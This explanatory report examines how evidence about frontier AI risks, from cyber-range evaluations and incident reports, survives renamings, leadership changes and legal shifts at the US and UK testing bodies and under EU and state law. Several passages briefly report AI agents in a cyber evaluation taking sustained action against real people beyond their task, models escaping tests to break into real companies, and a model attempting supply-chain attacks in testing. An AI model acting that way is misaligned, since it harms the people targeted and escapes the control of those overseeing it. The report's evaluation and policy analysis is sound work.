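# How Evidence About Frontier AI Risks Survives Changes of Regulator and Testing Regime

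## What the evidence is and how a change of regime can break it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer without supervision, so its dangers are hard to list in advance. Since 2023, governments, developers and some outside laboratories have tested these models, mainly for the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also collect incident reports, which are notices that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

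A testing regime consists of the body that runs the tests, the law or order behind it, the tests themselves and the rules for reporting. A transition is a change in any of these parts, with or without a change of government. The United States and Britain have both gone through several. Transitions matter because a test result stays useful only if somebody keeps it, knows how the testers got it and can compare it with a newer one.

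### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and the word covers three different kinds of measurement. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its best performance with good prompts, software tools and plenty of computing time, an effort called elicitation. Behavioural evaluations measure how a model tends to act, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls its propensities. Safeguard evaluations measure how well the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model hold up against a user trying to get past them.

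OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, shows why the three should be kept separate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, reports that success on the "hard" tier of a set of hacking challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* relays that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model out of its refusals, against 59% for Sol. A file that recorded only "safer than Sol" would be right about Astra's behaviour in that simulation and its safeguards, but badly wrong about its hacking ability.

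### One test from start to result

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from the newest large test, which used a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that serves as a target, and this one imitates a fictional company with valuable commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority, helped review the design. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it planted no deliberate way in, unlike in its earlier ranges. The work took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

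Each run began with the model on a machine with standard attack tools and a network connection but no login details. The model was given only its goal, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes as recovering the scrambled password of the administrator account in the research part of the network. Its cyber safeguards were off, so the test measured only capability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of that model between 10 and 13 November, and had expected no public model to complete the range in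 2026.

The test conditions matter as much as the score. Nobody was defending the network, an important Windows protection was off, and a router error let the models reach internal servers that should have been harder to get to. These conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company with hardened defences. However, AISI thinks better tools or a bigger budget could have raised the results, so it calls them a floor. Details like these are easy to lose. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and the router error but calls the network "weakly defended", which was AISI's description of the easier range it had used in April. That mistake appeared within days, when the original was one click away, so similar mistakes can certainly happen over three years and two reorganisations.

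### Four sources, four views

Government testers can examine unreleased models from competing companies and compare what they find with secret information about real threats. The US testing office, a small unit inside the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with the office allow testing in classified settings, according to the office's statement in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No rival developer would get such access, and few outside laboratories could, but the office still depends on what the companies choose to provide.

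Developers have the most evidence and get it first. They know what is in the training data, what went wrong during development and how well models performed before any outsider had used them. As Bengio and colleagues point out, much of this stays private, partly for ordinary commercial reasons. Before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out the "Critical" level of its risk scale, which covers models able to break into many well-defended systems without human help. Only OpenAI could have given that warning at the time.

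Outside evaluators such as Irregular usually have less access than either. But they can apply the same yardstick to different companies' models, and that yardstick does not depend on a government office staying open. Their results also provide a check on other estimates. When the UK institute estimated how fast cyber ability was growing, it compared its figure with one from METR, a research non-profit that measures software skills with different tasks, and the two were close.

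Incident reports are the only source of evidence that starts from events nobody planned as a measurement. In August 2026 the UK institute reported an incident from one of its own cyber evaluations, in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. An evaluation result could not have conveyed this, because the evaluation itself had gone wrong. But incident reports have no denominator. Ten reports in a year may mean that a model is dangerous, that it is widely used, or that whoever reports the incidents is conscientious. Bengio and colleagues find incident reporting too limited to judge how well current safety practices work.

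### How evidence accumulates

Results gain value when they add up, and they do so in three ways.

One kind of evidence is a trend over time. The UK institute keeps a set of short hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months; by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. That raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable, although this understates what recent ones can do. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend would survive the loss of one result but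 not the loss of the common test. That test is already becoming too easy, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

More evidence can also lower the upper bound on how often a model fails. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in any one run. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level. After 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be about 1%, and after 3,000 about 0.1%. If an office loses half its records, the bound it can defend doubles. Two offices can pool their runs, but only if they tested the same model in comparable conditions and counted the same thing as a failure. Small samples leave much more uncertainty. By the same equation, twelve successes out of twelve on Zero Energy are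 compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

The evidence also includes improved testing methods, which may stay useful longer than the results they came with. After the August incident, the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most work around the start of October with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs and a review of its test design (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Because of the router error in Zero Energy, a new version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Testers also learned that models keep improving on long attacks as the token budget rises to 100 million and probably beyond. A new team that didn't know this could run the same test with a small token budget and report in good faith that the model was harmless.

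Whether evidence accumulates matters to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major laws take years. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench rules that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed in the meantime. Their report recommends neither course. Waiting is useful only if evidence builds up during the wait. If a transition wipes out the record halfway through, the public will have been exposed to the risks and the government will know little more than when it started. A government that acts early also needs the record, because later results are how anyone would find out that a rule was mistaken.

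### From mandate to reuse

Six links connect a government's decision to look into AI risk with a later decision that draws on the findings. A mandate gives some body the task and the money. Access lets that body test the right version of a model, with the right safeguards on or off. The test produces results, and the record preserves them along with the model version, the budget and the known flaws. Publication lets outsiders check them. Reuse, the purpose of the other five, applies the findings to a rule, a warning, a better test or a comparison with the next model. Zero Energy went through all six within weeks. The day after AISI published, Help Net Security reported the NCSC's advice that organisations revisit their risk assessments, which, according to Diario TI, meant treating any from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

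A break early in the chain stops new evidence altogether, while a late break lets the earlier work continue but hides it from outsiders. A government can also use evidence that has not been published. The UK institute tested over 30 models in its first two years and shared the results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Evidence can go straight from record to reuse in this way, but it then depends on what a few institutions retain.

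### Five kinds of transition

Transitions differ in where they strike the chain.

| Kind of transition | Link it strikes first | What can go wrong there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New name or mission | Mandate | The office drops a subject, and its series of results ends |
| New leaders | Access and reuse | Trust with developers and influence in government start again from little |
| Lost legal basis | Mandate, then access | Developers stop supplying models, and nobody has a duty to keep the files |
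| Replaced tests | Test | Old and new figures no longer measure the same thing |
| Closed publication | Publication | Outsiders cannot check results or build on them |

A new name alone may change little. The US AI Safety Institute's core work stayed largely the same when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a former member of the institute's staff, saw Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" as branding. The new American mission did affect the second link, though, because CAISI renegotiated its access agreements with developers to fit that mission.

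Changes of leader have been harder on the US office. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Testing continued throughout, but reuse of the results seems to have suffered. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the office apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, with little effect on the decision. Leadership may not be the main reason, since no law obliges anyone to heed the office's findings. As Reich notes, Congress never authorised or funded the office. It depends instead on orders and agreements, which officials can withdraw without a vote.

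Replacing a test can be the right decision and still break the series of results. The Last Ones, the UK AISI's April range, has 32 steps in nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps and completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warned at the time that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it built harder ones. But a score of 22 steps on the old range can't be converted into a result on Zero Energy until the two tests are linked, which means putting them on one scale.

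Closed publication is the clearest case of a late break. In June 2026 administration officials told the US office to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, but it kept testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In November the office was still not publishing, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. By then it had a third name, CAISSI, and no permanent head. The small office had gone through several kinds of transition in about seven months, and because its reports were closed, nobody outside could tell which of its series of results were still intact.

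## Testing bodies that exist at a government's discretion in the United States and Britain

None of those changes to the US office needed a vote in Congress. The US office and the UK institute both date from November 2023, and no law created either body or set its task. Politicians set them up by announcement, and later politicians have changed them in much the same way.

The two bodies have still fared very differently. By late 2026 the UK institute was in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and was due to receive more funding. In the US, security agencies had taken over part of the office's work, and the White House was making major decisions about frontier models largely without it.

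### What such a body rests on

A minister, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, can create a testing body without a statute by declaring that it exists and listing its tasks, and a successor can rewrite that list at any time. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave the UK institute a new name and focus in Munich on 14 February 2025. Both took effect that day, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent department.

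The unit relies on its parent department to employ staff, keep files and sign agreements, which it can't do in its own right. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, made their early testing agreements with NIST (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This gives some protection, because an agreement with the parent need not lapse when the unit changes its name. But relying on a parent also means that a new government can move the unit, put it under a different minister or abolish the department around it.

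The US office's funding changes more slowly because Congress votes on it each year, so a president who wanted a much bigger office would have to wait. Congress's own rules can also limit increases. In June 2026, House members tried to authorise more money, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, Transformer reports.

American presidents can also issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and can draw on powers Congress has already delegated. A president can use an order to place duties on companies without a new law, and the next president can cancel it by signing another.

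| Date | What happened | What it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute | Announcements |
| July 2024 | Labour replaces the Conservatives in Britain and keeps the institute | Nothing |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | One line in another order |
| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | A minister's speech |
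| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI, with a new task list | A statement by the commerce secretary |
| June 2026 | Security agencies get the job of assessing models' hacking skills | Executive Order 14409 |
| July 2026 | The UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office | A prime minister's reshuffle |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | An order about vocabulary |
| October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | A social media post |
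| November 2026 | News emerges that US staff are to report to the White House | An informal request |

### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the commerce secretary to make companies report on the largest models they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied for its legal force on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

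Companies had to describe their training plans and their protection against intruders. They had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how those weights were protected from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies were to report whatever they had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of models to influence events, and models' ability to copy themselves.

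The reporting duty began at 10²⁶ computing operations for one model, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, so the government would have known about the machines as well as the training runs. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

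This was a good design for conveying evidence while it was in effect, because every company above the threshold was asked the same questions on a continuing basis, whatever it thought of the administration.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it in one line among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Trump also told two senior advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a second order, 14179, set up a similar review of every policy and regulation that stemmed from 14110.

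Arrangements that did not depend on Biden's order survived. Trump informed the House in March 2025 that the emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect under a 2015 declaration, which Biden's order had amended. The testing institute also survived because it worked through voluntary agreements. A later president could probably restore something like the reporting duty within months, but the new series of reports would begin after a gap.

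### Two new names and one list of tasks

By 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from its name. On 27 May Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said publicly that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

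The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the renamed center the government's main contact with industry for voluntary testing. Its staff were to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center was also to examine foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

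Biden's order covered models that copy themselves, but Lutnick's list doesn't mention them. The words "such as" mean the office could still study the subject, but a small office will usually start with what its minister has named. By the summer of 2026, when models escaped from tests and broke into real companies, the public worried most about roughly this kind of behaviour. Still, the testing continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the new name as a continuation of the core mission with support from both parties, which seems fair for the national security tests.

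The center's next name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutory material, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI".

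Someone who searches the office's papers in 2030 will still need to know that one subject has two names. The legal definition of AI may also change. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order keeps the existing definition only for now, and that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, any law or reporting rule that relied on it would cover fewer systems.

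Meanwhile the staff kept testing. In July 2026, a month after officials had told them to stop publishing, they released an assessment of a Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability. That comparison requires comparable results for the older models, so at least this series had lasted through a new name and two changes of director. The office was also still writing guidance. In late 2026 NIST was inviting comments, until 22 February 2027, on its draft advice for measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model.

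### Classified tests and the NSA's double role

By then, models with powerful hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had upset the administration's hands-off approach. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three departments 60 days to do the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA).

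Their tasks included building a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and designing a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. The framework was ready by the deadline, according to a White House official whom Stanciuc cites.

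The Congressional Research Service finds some of these tasks similar to Biden's, but the differences are large for anyone trying to keep a record. Biden's requirement was compulsory and applied above a published computing threshold, so a company could work out for itself whether it was covered. Trump's framework is voluntary, covers only hacking and depends on a secret score. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government's coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order also provided no new money.

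The US office did not lead any of this. The order requires only that the three departments consult the director of NIST. Hindustan Times reports that some officials complained that a new group had received work the office was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week discussed AI threats without including the office. Lutnick's task list had made this easier by giving the office the lead on unclassified evaluations. When the White House decided that the important cyber tests should be secret, it had an obvious reason to put someone else in charge.

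In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order is a little less clear than that, because the three departments develop the process together and the director makes the "determination", which could mean only setting the threshold or also deciding which models meet it. Either way, the judges all work for the government. If a new director raises the threshold, fewer models will count as covered, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether models became less dangerous or the threshold changed.

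One reason to keep such a test secret is that developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published one. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from the research centres that already work for it under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The agencies would keep the final decision, and Liu doesn't ask them to publish the test. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on the developers' money. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money. But a second group of people would still know how the classified test worked after the first group had moved on.

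### The White House takes a closer interest

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after leading developers agreed to a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They coordinate the government's AI work and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that they have 120 days, or until the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. None of the four comes from the Commerce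 Department, where the US office has its staff and its testing experience.

In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the office's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the office, so the extent of the arrangement is uncertain.

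The informal reporting line is the hardest change since 2023 to trace because, unlike a published executive order, it may leave no written record. A future director could find that a series of tests stopped in October 2026 without learning whether the staff ran out of time or somebody asked them to drop it.

### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023. Critics expected it to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute does not approve or ban models. Labour kept it after coming to power in July 2024, although ministers could have closed it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

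The renaming seven months later changed the institute's work slightly. DSIT ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It added a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, to study problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and announced closer work with defence scientists. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which appears to have been true of its tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

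A bigger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over as prime minister, without a change of governing party, and abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the new structure on 22 July. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the civil service, and the prime minister's office gained a new AI Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained a cabinet seat. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, warned in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that any such restructuring brings administrative friction. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports critics' fears that the government would pay less attention to AI safety.

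The institute's output shows little sign of that so far, as the Zero Energy results came out four months after the move. But the institute now shares a department with officials whose job is to increase the use of AI. The US office has the same problem because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth.

The UK institute was highly regarded in 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that its findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the institute, which already existed at the British government's discretion, also depended on the US government's discretion for access to American models. In September there were reports that the White House had asked American developers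 to withhold new models from British testers, and Narayan did not confirm until October that the institute was testing the latest generation.

### How large the funding gap is

Published comparisons of the US and British budgets differ mainly because they count American funding differently. ABC News gives the US office $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, which it counts as about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. The eightfold gap is the better guide to regular funding, since the loan will run out.

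The Indian Express mentions £360 million (about $480 million) of government money for the UK institute, next to the $10 million that the US office would receive in 2026. At $80–90 million a year, the British sum would cover between five and six years, so the 48-to-one ratio between the two figures probably doesn't compare annual budgets.

In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover roughly two more years of spending at the rate calculated above, though the article doesn't specify the funding period. The British institute had about 100 staff in May. Transformer estimates that this is more than three times the American total, which would put the US office at about 30 people.

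### Why the outcomes differ

Money explains part of the difference. A bigger team can test more safeguards on more models, and Transformer notes that the documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US office with none. Some American findings may be secret, however. But the small budget doesn't explain why the White House passed over the office in 2026. The office's staff are widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington, and they had results to offer. Influence can also bring money. The UK institute got the £120 million three months after it moved to the centre of government, although a run of alarming incidents had also shown the need for more funding.

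Ties to security agencies don't explain much on their own, because a powerful security agency can either make use of a testing body's work or replace it. Both governments turned their institutes towards security in 2025. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helps with the tests and acts on the results, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director that September. In the United States, the NSA, which is similar to GCHQ, received the testing assignment itself.

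Party conflict explains the end of Biden's order but little after that. The US office's testing survived the change of party intact. Its worst months came in 2026, under the president whose commerce secretary had relaunched it. Hindustan Times describes rivalry among Trump's officials over who should evaluate models, and a feud with Anthropic, a former employer of the director the White House removed in April. Britain's institute also came through a change of party unharmed, then lost its parent department in a reshuffle within Labour.

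Where AI developers are based may matter more than any of this. Britain has no major AI developer, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, so a bad result from the UK institute rarely threatens a British company's product, whereas a bad result in the United States can threaten an American one. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Transformer traces the Anthropic decision to a struggle for influence among cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders. When test results can affect decisions like these, more people want to control the office that produces them. Two countries are too few to prove this, but if it is right, the UK institute should expect more interference once ministers can use its findings to stop a release.

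### The case for political direction

An elected government pays for these tests and has to answer for the dangers it overlooks, so it has a good claim to decide which dangers to test for first. Biden's choice of subjects was also political. Discretion also lets testing change quickly. The UK institute could start work on criminal misuse without waiting for Parliament, and a statute written in 2023 might have tied testers to methods that newer models have made outdated.

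Closeness to the White House could also help the US office. ABC News reports that some people argue it would bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The Anthropic decision supports their argument, since the office's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but people closer to the president made the decision. Britain is an encouraging example, since Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

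The critics quoted in the same report fear that officials might alter or mute the office's findings to suit the industry. The British arrangement is safer in this respect because the government announced it publicly and the institute still publishes, so a minister who pressured the testers would risk exposure. The American reporting line is informal, and most of the results are not public. A government may reasonably choose what gets tested, but if it also influences the findings, they stop being evidence. This would harm the White House too, because it would be making decisions about dangerous models using findings that its own staff had softened.

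### Proposals for a statute

In late June 2026 the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to Transformer, the bill would write the US office's present role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the office out of NIST immediately and give it the new job of licensing private auditors. Most Democrats objected to the draft's provision overriding state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Under either bill, abolishing the office would require a vote in Congress. But writing the present role into law would leave the White House as free to ignore the office's findings as it was in 2026.

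British ministers have discussed legislation mainly in relation to companies and incidents. In August Narayan said that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation came to seem useful, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The October plans were more modest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, but none that would give the institute its own legal footing. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

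## Testing duties written into law

Biden's reporting duty was in an executive order, so Trump could end it with one line in a list of revoked orders. Repealing a federal statute requires a majority vote in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the repeal. This usually takes months, which gives the law's supporters time to organise.

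A statute can protect a testing office and its staff and budget, or it can protect the supply of evidence by putting duties on developers, but doing one doesn't achieve the other. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the US office into law, but companies could still refuse to let it test their models. California has required developers to report since January 2026 without creating an office to test their models.

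Lawmakers can also remove a statutory duty before it takes effect. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 to regulate systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Legislators postponed its start date, and in May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement, so companies never had to produce the evidence that the original demanded. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

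### How long agencies and programmes survive

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of the US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. Political scientists had long assumed that agencies almost never were. Termination became more likely when politicians hostile to an agency came to power. Lewis counted agencies set up by presidents and department heads on their own as well as those created by statute, so 62% isn't the rate for statutory agencies alone. It is still a reason not to assume that either kind will be permanent.

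*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, traces every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, where a programme is a particular activity that Congress authorises and pays for. It separates the programmes that Congress ended from those it restructured, merged or cut. Terminations and restructurings were both common. A programme was most at risk when the party make-up of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created it.

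On this evidence, a testing law that one party passes alone is likely to be vulnerable after the next large shift in power between the parties, so votes from the other party are worth some concessions. But neither study measured what happened to the agencies' knowledge. The US testing office has survived every change since 2023 but has stopped publishing, while an agency merged into another may pass on its files and test series intact.

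### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member countries. Its strictest duties for models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, falls into this category. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including by having testers attack the model and recording the results. Developers must also assess and reduce the wider risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

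The EU AI Act requires each developer to keep an up-to-date technical file that includes its evaluation results. But the file stays with the company until the AI Office, the European Commission unit responsible for these rules, asks for it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further and gives developers that sign it a recognised way of showing that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, including its evaluations, around the time of release, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The law therefore requires companies to produce the evidence, but the regulator receives it without a request largely because of the code. If a signatory pulled out, it would still have to test its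 models, but the AI Office would have to request the results.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office finds the documents insufficient or suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so the records for older models, which are the starting point for measuring any trend, will arrive last.

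The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026. Partly because the technical standards were late, the proposal allowed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, including the start of enforcement. It also proposed that the AI Office take on supervision of many applications that developers build on their own models.

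This legal basis is sturdier than the American or British one. The AI Office is an administrative creation that the Commission could rename or reorganise, but the powers would survive because the Act gives them to the Commission. Changing the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. However, the Commission can change the computing threshold on its own unless Parliament or the governments object, and a higher threshold would remove some models from the record. The Act also allows fines without requiring the Commission to impose them, so a Commission that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington could choose not to fine anyone.

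### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act has been enacted but takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

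SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

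Under SB 53, the company chooses the tests and must follow its own plan. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. This helps with comparisons over time, because a company can still replace a test that has become embarrassing, but it can't do so silently if the change is material. Enforcement is weaker, since only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

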